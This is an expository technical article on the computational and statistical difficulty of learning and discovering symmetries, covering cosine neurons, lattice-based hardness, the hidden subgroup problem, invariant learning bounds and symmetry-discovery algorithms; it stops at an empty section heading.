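The input x has d coordinates, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The secret w is a unit vector, ⟨w, x⟩ is the position of x along w, and γ is the frequency of the cosine. The output doesn't change when x moves at right angles to w or by 1/γ along w. These shifts determine w up to its sign, and w and −w give the same function, so finding the shift symmetries is the same problem as learning the function. The same is true of parity, which is also a cosine because cos(π·s·x) is +1 when s·x is even and −1 when it is odd.

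A guess close to w usually doesn't help find w. With d = 100 and γ = 20, the output repeats every 0.05 units, while the data spread over several units. If a guess is about three degrees away from w, the correlation between its outputs and the true ones is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Averages over the data therefore contain almost no information about w. The function is still simple enough that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, of width polynomial in γ, approximates it well on any bounded region.

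How hard the problem is depends on β, the largest error an adversary may add to each label:

| Error β | What is possible |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Nothing, because the errors can turn every label into 0 |
| A small constant | About d·log(γ/β) examples identify w, but the known method tries exponentially many directions |
| 1 over a fixed power of d, with γ at least 2√d | No polynomial-time method can beat a constant guess by a useful margin, if a standard lattice assumption holds |
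| Below exp(−(d log d)³) | A polynomial-time method recovers w from d + 1 examples |

Song and colleagues do not settle the cases between the last two rows, but they conjecture that the problem stays hard when the errors are only slightly larger than exponentially small. The result in the third row is stronger than a bound on gradient descent because it covers every polynomial-time algorithm, but weaker in that it depends on the assumption.

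### What the result assumes about lattices

A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. For example, (9, 4) and (7, 3) generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates. Their difference is (2, 1), and subtracting that three times from (7, 3) leaves (1, 0). So a lattice can contain vectors far shorter than the basis vectors used to describe it. The approximate shortest vector problem asks for a nonzero lattice vector whose length is within a given factor of the minimum. This is easy in two dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions the known methods fail unless the allowed factor is huge.

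Cryptographers assume that no polynomial-time algorithm, classical or quantum, achieves an approximation factor polynomial in the dimension on every lattice. The problem is not known to be NP-hard for these factors, so this assumption is separate from P ≠ NP. Because it concerns the hardest lattices, it is a weaker assumption than the average-case hardness of noisy parity.

Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, connect it to hidden directions. Their problem, continuous learning with errors, gives the searcher random inputs x with labels

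z = γ⟨w, x⟩ + noise, modulo 1,

so that only the fractional part survives. She has to tell these labels from random numbers between 0 and 1. When γ is at least 2√d and γ/β is at most polynomial, where β is now the width of the noise, an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate lattice problems.

The link comes from the problem of finding the lattice point u nearest to a given target t. The target is t = u + v, where v is the unknown offset. Every lattice has a dual, the set of vectors y whose inner product with every lattice vector is a whole number. Since ⟨y, u⟩ is a whole number, ⟨y, t⟩ and ⟨y, v⟩ have the same fractional part. Calculating this fractional part from t for many random dual vectors y, then adding a little noise, gives examples of the learning problem with v as the hidden direction. A solver for the learning problem would therefore find v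 and hence u. A quantum procedure then uses these solutions to produce shorter and shorter lattice vectors.

Applying cos(2πz) to each label z gives an example for learning a cosine neuron, because adding a whole number to z does not change the cosine, and small noise in z becomes small noise in the output. If the labels are random, no learner can predict their cosines better than a constant. The searcher therefore trains a cosine learner and tests it on fresh examples. If the learner beats the constant, the labels depend on a hidden direction. The same argument works for any periodic activation without steep jumps.

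*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) directly reduces ordinary Learning With Errors to the continuous version, so a solver for the continuous version would also yield classical algorithms for some worst-case lattice problems. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) shows that fitting polynomials solves the detection problem at frequency γ in time d^O(γ²). The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time at a fixed frequency such as γ = 2, even with noise. If Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no method is much faster than fitting polynomials over a range of frequencies.

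### Why almost perfect labels make it easy

Song and colleagues' method for nearly noise-free labels uses the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which finds fairly short lattice vectors by doing the subtractions above systematically. The method first inverts the cosine, which gives the distance from γ⟨w, x⟩ to the nearest whole number.

In one dimension the only unknown is a frequency, c. Suppose we measure how far c·x is from the nearest whole number, and get 0.3 at x = 1 and 0.19 at x = 1.3. The first reading means that c is one of 0.3, 0.7, 1.3, 1.7 and so on. Of the values below 6, only 3.7 also fits the second reading, since 1.3 × 3.7 = 4.81, which is 0.19 from 5. But if each reading could be off by 0.01, a frequency of 1.69 would fit too.

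Each example leaves a sign and a whole number unknown, so 101 examples in 100 dimensions leave more than 10²⁰⁰ plausible combinations. If the searcher knew the right combination, she could solve ordinary linear equations for w. She can find it because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions satisfy some equation λ₁x₁ + … + λ_(d+1)x_(d+1) = 0, whose coefficients she can calculate. The values γ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ must satisfy the same equation, so the unknown signs and whole numbers are the coefficients in a sum of known quantities that equals exactly zero.

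LLL searches for this combination in a specially built lattice. Each whole-number combination becomes a vector containing its coefficients and its sum multiplied by an enormous number. The true combination sums to zero, so its vector is short, while the multiplier makes the vectors of unrelated combinations extremely long. LLL can return a vector exponentially longer than the shortest one, but with a large enough multiplier, only multiples of the true combination are short enough for it to return. Noise breaks this method because the true combination then no longer sums to zero.

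For d = 100, the guarantee requires labels accurate to about 42 million decimal places, although fewer may be enough in practice. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes that researchers tend to regard methods that get around statistical query bounds as brittle and impractical, and this method fits that description.

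The cosine neuron is hard only for someone limited to random examples. With queries, a searcher could move along one coordinate axis at a time and work out the size of each coordinate of w from how fast the output oscillates. Moving along two axes together would give the relative signs. Anyone who has the weights can read w directly.

*Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) gives an efficient quantum algorithm for learning periodic neurons. A difference in data access also explains the apparent conflict with the lattice result. The algorithm receives averages measured on quantum superpositions of examples, while the lattice result concerns ordinary labelled examples, which are believed to be insufficient even for a learner with a quantum computer.

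### The lattice attack of November 2026

In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. It applies to structured lattices, which cryptographers use for efficiency. These lattices have symmetries that everyone knows in advance. Shifting a block of a lattice vector's coordinates by one place, and changing the sign of the coordinate that wraps round, produces another lattice vector.

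The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) attributes the speed-up to this kind of algebraic structure. It adds that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the current standards. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when the structured blocks are extremely large, whereas the standards fix their size at 256, 512 or 1,024.

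According to CIRG, Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. The hardness of learning periodic neurons rests on approximate lattice problems for arbitrary lattices, so the new attack does not weaken it. An efficient learner for noisy cosine neurons would yield an algorithm for these problems that works on every lattice, including those with no useful structure.

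### The hidden subgroup problem

Simon's problem and period finding are both cases of the hidden subgroup problem. *Problems in group theory motivated by cryptography* (2018) says that a function f on a group G hides a subgroup H if f(g₁) = f(g₂) exactly when g₂ = g₁h for some h in H. The task is to find H from the values of f.

H is then the invariance group of f, with G acting on itself as the reference group. The definition also includes the promise that two elements have the same output only if a symmetry connects them, so a single match reveals a symmetry. Most functions do not satisfy this promise. For example, majority on three bits gives the same output on four inputs, but no nontrivial flip pattern preserves it.

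In Simon's problem, G is the group of flip patterns and H contains only 0 and s. For aˣ mod N, G is the integers under addition and H is the multiples of the period. The noise-free labels of continuous learning with errors have the same form, with G as the shifts of d-dimensional space, but in that problem the searcher gets random examples instead of queries.

Flip patterns and shifts commute, meaning the order in which we apply two of them doesn't matter. Quantum computers efficiently solve the hidden subgroup problem for finite commutative groups. The Fourier transform removes the random starting point and leaves simple equations for H.

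This approach becomes difficult when the group isn't commutative. The simplest open case is the dihedral group, the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Greg Kuperberg's quantum algorithm for this case is faster than exponential but slower than polynomial. As *The Hidden Subgroup Problem* (2010) explains, Oded Regev showed that a particular kind of solution to the dihedral case would give an efficient algorithm for a version of the shortest vector problem. So this well-known obstacle to finding hidden subgroups is closely tied to the lattice assumption behind periodic neurons.

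Permutation groups are the other main open case. Graph symmetries fit the same form. For example, in a graph with three vertices and edges 1–2 and 2–3, the function f maps each of the six reorderings of the labels to the relabelled graph. The result depends only on which label ends up in the middle, so there are three different graphs and each appears twice, as in Simon's problem. The hidden subgroup consists of the graph's automorphisms, which are the identity and the swap of labels 1 and 3.

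*Quantum factoring, discrete logarithms and the hidden subgroup problem* describes how to decide whether two connected graphs are isomorphic by placing them side by side as a single graph and looking for an automorphism that exchanges them. An efficient algorithm for finding hidden subgroups of permutation groups would therefore solve graph isomorphism efficiently, but nobody has found one. Mark Ettinger, Peter Høyer and Emanuel Knill proved that a polynomial number of quantum queries provides enough information to identify a hidden subgroup of any finite group, but there is no known general method for extracting that information efficiently.

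The hidden subgroup version may be harder than graph isomorphism. *Quantum algorithms for algebraic problems* (2008) points out that the reduction discards the structure of the graph, and that solving the general permutation problem would also determine whether two error-correcting codes are equivalent, which is at least as hard as graph isomorphism and possibly harder. A program such as nauty has the graph itself, so it can count each vertex's neighbours and rule out most relabellings at once. A searcher who can only query f sees the relabelled graphs as meaningless labels and cannot rule out relabellings this way.

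## What knowing the symmetry gains, and what the learner's own symmetry costs

Someone who knows all the flip symmetries of a parity can write down the function, but knowing the secret shift in Simon's problem still leaves half of the function's values to look up. Most symmetries that engineers build into networks are more like Simon's shift. A network that predicts a molecule's energy can be built to ignore the order of the atoms, but it still has to learn which of the functions that ignore order is the right one.

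### Counting orbits

*On the hardness of learning under symmetries*, by Kiani, Le and colleagues, begins with the class of all yes/no functions on n random bits that a given group leaves unchanged. A statistical query learner, which receives only averages over the data, accurate to within a tolerance τ, needs at least τ²/(2p) queries to learn this class with error below a quarter. Here p is the probability that two random inputs fall in the same orbit.

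On 100 bits with no symmetry, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the function doesn't change when we rotate the bits around a ring, most orbits have 100 members, so p is about 100 times larger and the bound about 100 times smaller. The bound is still about 6 × 10²⁷ τ² queries. An orbit can't have more members than the group, so symmetry can't reduce the bound by a factor larger than the size of the group.

Very large groups can make the problem easy. If all 100! reorderings of a 100-bit input are symmetries, only the number of ones matters. Two random inputs agree on that number about 5.6% of the time, so the bound becomes trivial. But a large group isn't always enough. A directed graph on 15 nodes has 225 possible edges, counting edges from nodes to themselves, so there are about 5.4 × 10⁶⁷ such graphs. The 15! ways to relabel the nodes, about 1.3 trillion, still leave at least 4 × 10⁵⁵ orbits.

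These bounds are of little use for judging computational difficulty, because the class contains every invariant function. The value on one orbit therefore gives no information about the value on another, so any method needs labels for about half of the orbits to be right 75% of the time. A class so small that a few examples would identify the function is a better test of computational difficulty.

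### Parities of degree counts

Kiani and colleagues construct such a class from random graphs, flipping a coin to decide whether to include each possible edge. They count how many nodes have each out-degree, the number of edges leaving a node. The label indicates whether the number of nodes with out-degrees in a secret set S is odd, and a secret extra bit may reverse it.

Suppose a graph has four nodes with out-degrees 2, 1, 2 and 3. One node has degree 1, two have degree 2, one has degree 3, and none has degree 0 or 4. If S consists of degrees 1 and 2, the total is 1 + 2 = 3 and the label is 1. If S consists of degrees 1 and 3, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 and the label is 0. Relabelling the nodes changes none of the counts, so every function in the class is invariant.

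A small graph neural network, a type of network whose output ignores how the nodes are numbered, can compute any of these functions. For a node with degree d, the expression

ReLU(d − j + 1) − 2·ReLU(d − j) + ReLU(d − j − 1)

is 1 if d = j and 0 for every other whole number. Adding it up over the nodes gives the number of nodes with degree j. A second layer adds the counts in S and applies a zigzag function, also made of ReLU units, that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. For 15 nodes, each layer needs only 16 units.

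The learner has the same difficulty with parity as any method based on averages. If two graphs differ in which of their counts are odd, their labels are independent coin tosses over a random choice of S. The lower bound is again τ²/(2p), where p is now the probability that the same counts are odd in two random graphs. In a graph with 10,000 nodes, about 300 degrees are common enough that their counts are odd roughly half the time, so p is below 10⁻⁸⁰. Kiani and colleagues prove that the bound grows faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes.

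With noiseless labels, someone who knows the task's form can solve it easily by computing each graph's degree counts and finding S by Gaussian elimination. The network's invariance rules out every function that depends on how the nodes are numbered, but it leaves all the candidate parities possible.

*On Quantum Learning Advantage Under Symmetries* (Nguyen, Kieferová and Abbas, 2026) shows that the same class needs only about n queries if the averages come from measurements on a quantum superposition of labelled graphs. This advantage comes from the hidden parity rather than the relabelling symmetry. The paper also shows that, for the class of all invariant functions, the quantum and classical lower bounds agree up to constant factors for most commonly studied groups.

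Kiani and colleagues also trained networks on this task, using 225 random graphs with 15 nodes and a set S of seven degrees. Their graph network had three layers of graph convolution with 32 channels each, more than the task requires, and it failed to fit even the training graphs. Changing the optimiser and raising or lowering the learning rate by up to a factor of ten made almost no difference.

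The experiment is consistent with the theorem but doesn't test it. At 15 nodes, only a few degrees near the middle are common, so two random graphs have the same odd counts about once in 270 pairs. The lower bound is then about 135τ² queries, which is between one and two at a tolerance of τ = 0.1. The network's failure at this size must have some other cause, such as the small training set or the way the network averages over nodes.

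### Correlations and squares

For networks that output real numbers instead of yes or no, Kiani and colleagues use the correlational statistical query (CSQ) model. The learner chooses a function g(x) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of g(x)·y, to within the tolerance τ. Gradient descent on squared error fits this model because each entry of the gradient depends on the labels only through such an average. Correlational queries are as powerful as general statistical queries when the labels are +1 and −1, but weaker when the labels are real-valued.

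In this model, Kiani and colleagues prove lower bounds for several invariant classes with Gaussian inputs:

- **Graph networks with one layer of message passing.** If each node has d features, learning takes a number of queries exponential in a power of d, or else at least one extremely precise query.
- **Convolutional networks with one hidden layer.** The number of queries is exponential in a power of the input length n, divided by the square of the group's size. For n cyclic shifts, that means dividing by n², which hardly matters.
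- **Networks that first sort their inputs by absolute value.** The bound is n to a power proportional to log n, which is more than any polynomial but less than exponential.

A convolutional network trained on 500 examples from a hard class with 50 inputs fitted the training data but failed to predict new examples.

Invariant polynomials show that some of this hardness comes from the correlational model. Suppose the inputs are 100 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and flipping the sign of any of them leaves the label unchanged. The label is the product of |xᵢ| − ½ over four secret positions. There are 3,921,225 possible sets of four, and the products for different sets are uncorrelated, so a correlational learner has to search among them. Knowing three of the positions doesn't help it predict the label.

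The task is much easier for a learner that can also average the square of the label. The square tends to be larger when |xᵢ| is far from ½ at a secret position, and it is unrelated to the other positions, so the learner can find all four secret positions by testing the 100 positions one at a time. Kiani and colleagues extend an existing algorithm based on this idea to invariant polynomials with few terms. This approach fails for parity because the labels are +1 or −1, so their square is always 1.

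### The saving in examples

Known symmetry has a clearer benefit for the amount of data. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result that a finite group multiplies the effective number of samples by its size is part of a formula that also covers continuous groups. With n examples and noise of variance σ², the error of invariant kernel regression is proportional to

(σ²V/n)^(s/(s + d/2)),

where s measures the smoothness of the target, and V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of orbits. A finite group divides V by the group's size and leaves d unchanged. A continuous group can also reduce d, which makes the error fall faster as data accumulates.

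Some functions of three points on a sphere don't change when we rotate all three points together. Each point has two coordinates, so the inputs have six dimensions, but rotations account for three of them, leaving three. For such a function with smoothness s = 6, knowing the symmetry raises the exponent in the error rate from 0.67 to 0.8. Cutting the error by a factor of 100 then takes about 316 times as much data instead of 1,000. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor for targets of this smoothness.

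*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that for kernels on a sphere, invariance always reduces the number of samples needed, but the reduction approaches a factor of the group's size only as the sample grows.

These gains don't contradict the lower bounds for graph networks. A shortage of data isn't what makes degree-count parities hard to learn, since Gaussian elimination needs only a few more examples than there are degrees. Soleymani and colleagues show that regression under a known symmetry can run in polynomial time, but the error formula also depends on how sharply the target varies. That dependence can cancel the benefit for a function that oscillates as quickly as the cosine neurons do.

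### When the training procedure has a symmetry

A training procedure can have symmetries even if the network doesn't. If we shuffle the pixels of every image in a dataset in the same way, a person can no longer recognise the images, but a fully connected network learns just as well as before. Its first-layer weights start out as independent random numbers from one distribution, so no pixel has a special role. A network trained and tested on the shuffled images therefore has the same distribution of predictions as one trained and tested on the originals.

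*On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) calls such a procedure equivariant. Shuffling a single image can still change the trained network's output, so equivariant training doesn't make the network invariant. If the starting weights are also equally likely to be positive or negative, training is equivariant to changing the signs of inputs. If they are Gaussian, it is equivariant to all rotations of the input space. Training a convolutional network has much less of this symmetry. With suitable treatment of the image borders, it is equivariant to shifts but not to arbitrary shuffles.

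An equivariant procedure that can learn f can also learn every function that the group turns f into. The procedure therefore has to be good enough for the whole orbit of f, even if the user cares about only one member. Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure how demanding this is by the alignment

C = max over h of the average over g of (average over x of f(g·x)·h(x))²,

where h ranges over functions whose average square is 1. If C is small, no single function h correlates well with a typical member of the orbit, so no single direction of improvement suits most of them.

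### Three bits among fifty

The parity of three bits among 50 has an orbit of 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 functions under reordering of the bits, one for each set of three positions. These parities are orthogonal, so the squares of h's correlations with them add up to at most 1, and the average square is at most 1/19,600. An h that is itself one of the parities reaches that limit, so C = 1/19,600.

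The theorem concerns gradient descent with clipped gradients and added random noise. After k steps, the probability that the network's squared error is at least ε better than that of a trivial prediction is at most

ηR√(kC)/(2τ) + C/ε.

Here η is the step size, R is the limit on the length of the network's own gradient, and τ is now the size of the random noise added to each weight at each step.

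Both terms come from comparing two training runs, one with the real labels and one with the trivial prediction in place of the labels. The gradients of the two runs differ only by a correlation with the target, whose typical size is at most R√C. If this correlation is small compared with the noise, the runs are hard to tell apart, and the difference between them grows only as the square root of the number of steps. The second term accounts for the chance that a network trained without information about the target happens to match it.

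If ηR equals τ and ε is 0.01, the bound stays below one half for about the first 19,000 steps. With a tenth of the noise, it stays below one half for only about 190 steps, so the noise assumption matters a great deal in a problem this small. For a parity of 25 bits among 50, the orbit has 1.3 × 10¹⁴ members, and even with a tenth of the noise the bound stays below one half for about a trillion steps.

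The computation needed for three bits is large but polynomial, since the orbit grows like n³. This agrees with the experiments of Barak and colleagues, whose networks learned sparse parities. Simpler terms in the target can reduce the computation further. Abbe and Boix-Adserà write bits as ±1 and contrast the product x₁x₂x₃ with the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. With the sum, a network can find one position among 50, then one among the remaining 49, then one among 48, instead of one set of three positions among 19,600.

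Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, applies the same method to a function from number theory. The Möbius function is 0 for a whole number with a repeated prime factor. Otherwise, it is +1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. For example, it is +1 at 6, −1 at 30 and 0 at 12. A fully connected network trained with noisy gradient descent on numbers' remainders after division by many primes, or on their digits in a prime base, can't do noticeably better than always answering 0 once the numbers are large enough. Pozdnyakov notes that the theorem doesn't cover a different encoding, a less symmetric training procedure or a different method, though he expects them to fail too.

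Training can fail even when the orbit is small. The parity of all 50 bits is the only member of its orbit under reordering, and changing signs can only negate it, so the alignment is 1 and the theorem doesn't rule out learning it. Yet fully connected networks with Gaussian starting weights fail to learn it in experiments that Abbe and Boix-Adserà cite. Abbe and Boix-Adserà show that a network can do better than chance on it if its weights start at 0, +1 or −1, and leave the Gaussian case open. The theorem also requires the data distribution to have the same symmetry as the training procedure. Photographs don't satisfy this condition, since shuffling their pixels produces images that look nothing like real photographs.

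### A symmetric task that stays hard

Sometimes a task's symmetry would make it easy to learn, but the training procedure's symmetry makes it hard. For example, suppose each bit is +1 or −1, and the label is the sum of all the bits modulo 8, plus random noise. Reordering the bits doesn't change the sum, so a learner who knows this can average the labels for each possible number of −1s. For 50 bits, this takes a table of 51 entries.

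A fully connected network whose starting weights are symmetric about zero doesn't use this shortcut. Its training is equivariant to sign changes, so if it can learn this sum, it can also learn the sum after someone has secretly reversed the signs at a set B of positions. That sum is

n − 2·|B| − 2·(number of −1s) + 4·(number of −1s inside B).

The learner can see n and the number of −1s, and the size of B matters only modulo 4. Modulo 8, the last term is 0 if the number of −1s inside B is even and 4 if it is odd, so the task is to learn a parity over a secret set from noisy labels.

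Abbe and Boix-Adserà conclude that stochastic gradient descent on such a network can't learn the original sum accurately in polynomial time, under the cryptographic assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. The result requires noise only in the labels, not in the gradients.

### Extending a symmetry from one class to another

Training data often shows a symmetry for some classes and not for others. A child who has seen toys from every angle but a wardrobe only from the front still recognises a wardrobe lying on its side. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether ordinary networks also generalise a symmetry from the classes that show it to those that don't.

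In one experiment, researchers rotated handwritten digits to evenly spaced angles and trained networks on all the images except the upright ones of one digit. They then tested the networks on those upright images, and repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits. With eight angles, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did far worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved with more angles, which gave the missing pose closer neighbours.

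The failure on 6 and 9 happens partly because, when upright 9s are missing, the training data still contains upside-down 6s, which look the same but are labeled 6. The other digits mostly don't have this problem.

Perin and Deny explain the general pattern with a theory of very wide networks, which behave like kernel regression. Suppose the images of two classes alternate around a ring, with labels +1 and −1, and one image is missing. The kernel, which measures how similar the network treats two images as being, has one eigenvalue for each frequency around the ring. The error on the missing image is

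(1/λ for the alternating pattern) ÷ (average of 1/λ over all frequencies).

An error below 1 gives the right class. With four images and eigenvalues of 2, 1, 1 and ½, where the ½ belongs to the alternating pattern, the error is 2/1.125 ≈ 1.8 and the answer is wrong. If that eigenvalue rises to 2, the error falls to 0.67 and the answer is right. In experiments with fully connected networks, this happened when the two classes were further apart. Packing the images in an orbit more closely also reduced the error.

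Neither factor involves recognising that the other digits also rotate. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't already built into their architecture. Their evidence supports this for standard supervised training on rotated and shifted digits. The theory relies on approximations that they justify only by experiment, and it fits less well for convolutional networks that average over all positions in the last layer. Those networks handled missing shifts perfectly, because they are invariant to shifts by design, but they also made surprisingly small errors on missing rotations, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

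### Easy tasks without symmetry

A task can also be easy without having any symmetry to find. Let the label be

f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + … + nxₙ,

where each xᵢ is 0 or 1, and let the candidates be all combinations of bit flips and reorderings. Reordering the bits moves the weights to different positions, and since all the weights are different, this changes the function. Flipping a bit reverses the sign of its weight, and no reordering can repair that because all the original weights are positive. The only symmetry is the one that does nothing. But a learner who knows that the label is a weighted sum can find the weights from slightly more than n random examples by solving linear equations, and gradient descent finds them too.

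A task can be easy without symmetry, and knowing a task's symmetry doesn't guarantee that the task is easy. The flip symmetries of a parity determine the parity up to negation. For degree-count parities on 15 nodes, invariance under the 1.3 trillion relabellings rules out most functions of the graph but leaves all 65,536 possible sets S.

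## When symmetries can be found efficiently

A learner with only random examples can find an unknown symmetry group in polynomial time if the group makes up a reasonable share of a known finite reference group, a modest number of coefficients describes the function, and the function isn't too close to having further symmetries. Soleymani and colleagues proved this at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory and describe it as the first rigorous guarantee for symmetry discovery. Continuous symmetries such as rotations need a different method, which replaces the search with a set of linear equations.

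### Fitting with and without a symmetry

The algorithm describes a function by r coefficients, which are its weights in a sum of r fixed basis functions. In a small example, the inputs are random points on a sphere of radius √3, and the basis functions are the three coordinates. The coordinates are uncorrelated, and each has an average square of 1. The reference group consists of the six reorderings of the coordinates, and the unknown target is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 5x₃. The target's only nontrivial symmetry in this group is the swap of the first two coordinates.

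The learner estimates each coefficient by averaging the product of the label and the basis function over her examples. Suppose her noisy estimates are 2.1, 1.8 and 5.0. She then draws a reordering at random and finds the closest coefficients that it leaves unchanged. If it swaps the first two coordinates, she replaces 2.1 and 1.8 with their average, 1.95. The table shows the result for each reordering, with the average squared error that remains after subtracting the label noise.

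| Constraint | Fitted coefficients | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1, 1.8, 5.0 | 0.05 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 1.95, 1.95, 5.0 | 0.005 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 3.55, 1.8, 3.55 | 4.5 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 2.1, 3.4, 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Either rotation | 2.97, 2.97, 2.97 | 6.0 |

The true symmetry lowers the error because averaging cancels some of the noise, while every other constraint raises the error sharply. The learner can't see these errors directly, but she can compare the fits on fresh examples, where the label noise adds about the same amount to each. She keeps a reordering if it raises the error on these examples by no more than a threshold η, which has to be above zero because a finite set of examples measures the errors imprecisely. She then imposes all the reorderings she has kept at once, which gives a function with exactly those symmetries.

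In general, a transformation g acts on the r coefficients as an r × r matrix D(g), and the constraint is D(g)f = f. Checking a symmetry of an arbitrary circuit is coNP-hard because it involves every input, but here r linear equations cover all the inputs at once.

### Why random symmetries generate the group

The learner needs enough symmetries to generate the whole invariance group H, and random ones do this quickly. Suppose her symmetries so far generate a group K that is smaller than H. The size of a subgroup divides the size of the group, so K contains at most half of H. The next random symmetry therefore falls outside K at least half the time, and when it does, adding it at least doubles the size of K. This can happen at most log₂|H| times, so she needs at most 2·log₂|H| random symmetries on average. Soleymani and colleagues take a similar bound from Noga Alon and Yuval Roichman's 1994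 work on random Cayley graphs, which link the elements of a fixed finite group through randomly chosen ones.

Each draw from the reference group is a symmetry with probability one over the index. Suppose a function has 20 input coordinates, of which 19 are interchangeable and one is special. It has 19! symmetries (about 1.2 × 10¹⁷) among the 20! reorderings, so the index is 20. On average, the learner needs at most about 2,300 draws to find symmetries that generate all the others.

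If the coordinates instead form two interchangeable groups of ten, the index is 184,756. The learner then finds about one symmetry in every 185,000 random draws and may need 16 million draws in total. But if she suspects that the coordinates fall into interchangeable groups, she can test only the 190 swaps of two coordinates, because swaps generate every symmetry group of this type. A method that uses more knowledge of the candidates can therefore sometimes work even when the index is too large for random sampling.

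Random elements are also useful when the learner already knows the group. In *Learning with Exact Invariances in Polynomial Time* (2025), the same four researchers had shown how to impose a known finite group exactly, in time polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension and the logarithm of the group's size. That method imposes one constraint per generator, so it doesn't work for infinite groups, which may have no finite generating set.

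The 2026 paper avoids this problem by choosing random elements that single out the invariant functions without necessarily generating the group. For example, take functions on a circle that are sums of a constant and waves with one, two or three cycles per turn. A rotation leaves a wave with m cycles unchanged only if m times the rotation angle is a whole number of turns. A random angle almost surely does not meet this condition for any of the three waves. Requiring invariance under that single rotation therefore leaves only the constants, which are the functions that no rotation changes. In general, the number of random draws grows roughly as r², whatever the size of the group, and the learner needs to keep at most r of them.

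### What each assumption does

The limit on the number of coefficients makes both fitting and checking possible. An unconstrained fit of r coefficients to n examples has error proportional to r/n, so the learner needs many more examples than coefficients. Smooth functions can need infinitely many coefficients, so for these the algorithm keeps only the smoothest basis functions and adds more as the data grow. With a million examples of a function of smoothness 6 in three dimensions, it would keep about 16 basis functions. It can't detect a symmetry, or the lack of one, that shows up only in finer detail.

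The target must also be a random draw from the functions that H leaves unchanged, with no direction among them favoured. This matters because some functions nearly have extra symmetries. If the target in the example were 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2.1x₃, wrongly treating the swap of the first and third coordinates as a symmetry would add only 0.005 to the error, even with perfect estimates of the coefficients. Such near-symmetries are rare among random draws, but someone can construct them deliberately. The AND construction is an extreme case, since flipping b may change the output on only two inputs.

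The proof gives only a weak lower bound on the error that a wrong transformation adds. Suppose the learner tests 100 transformations, the invariant functions have ten dimensions, and she accepts a 5% chance of failure. Ignoring constant factors, the proof guarantees that each wrong transformation adds at least about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the function's average square to the error. Detecting a difference that small would take hundreds of millions of examples. A typical wrong transformation adds a tenth or more, which is far easier to detect. The polynomial guarantee therefore doesn't indicate how much data the method would need in practice, and Soleymani and colleagues report no experiments.

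Different groups can also leave exactly the same functions unchanged, and then no amount of data can distinguish them. For example, if rotating the bits never changes a function of three bits, then none of the six reorderings changes it either. In the theorem, such groups count as the same group.

The learner must also be able to draw random members of the reference group. This is easy for the group of all reorderings of a list, since shuffling the list gives a random member. Standard algorithms can also sample in polynomial time from any group of reorderings given by a list of generators. Sampling can be hard when the group is defined indirectly, for example as the automorphisms of a large graph. Soleymani and colleagues therefore assume that the learner has a source of random members and do not count the computation needed to build one.

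If all these conditions hold and r is fixed, the final error is proportional to the dimension of the space of invariant functions divided by n. No learner could improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it knew the symmetries from the start. The guarantee is weaker for smooth functions, where it only matches the error rate of a learner that ignores symmetry. Tahmasebi and Jegelka proved that a smaller error is possible, but it is not known whether a polynomial-time method can achieve it.

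### Why parity and Simon's function fall outside the theorem

The theorem concerns functions on smooth curved spaces such as spheres, so it doesn't apply directly to strings of bits. But the algorithm's linear algebra also works for bits, with parity functions as the basis, so comparing the two settings shows which conditions matter.

Half of all flip patterns are symmetries of parity, the largest share possible for a function that isn't fully symmetric, so parity meets the condition on the index as well as any such function can. Every other pattern reverses every output, so no pattern is nearly a symmetry. But a function of 50 bits can need 2⁵⁰ coefficients, about 10¹⁵, so a running time polynomial in r doesn't help.

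Allowing only parities of at most three bits reduces the number of parities to 20,876. If the secret set has at most three positions, the method works even with noisy labels. About 100 random flip patterns would usually include generators for all the symmetries. But to find the coefficients, the learner first measures how well the labels match each of the 20,876 parities. This is the same exhaustive search that already makes sparse parities easy to learn.

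If the secret set has four or more positions, the restricted method gives a wrong answer. The target is uncorrelated with all 20,876 basis functions, so the fitted coefficients are noise. Imposing any flip pattern removes some of that noise and doesn't raise the error, so the learner would conclude that the function has every possible flip symmetry. She could notice the mistake because her fit would predict no better than a constant.

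Simon's function fails both conditions. Its index is 2ⁿ⁻¹, so for 50 bits, a random flip pattern has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of being the secret one. Even someone who knew the secret would need 2⁴⁹ coefficients.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since Gaussian elimination finds all the symmetries of a parity from clean examples even though the function space is not small.

### Continuous symmetries and linear equations

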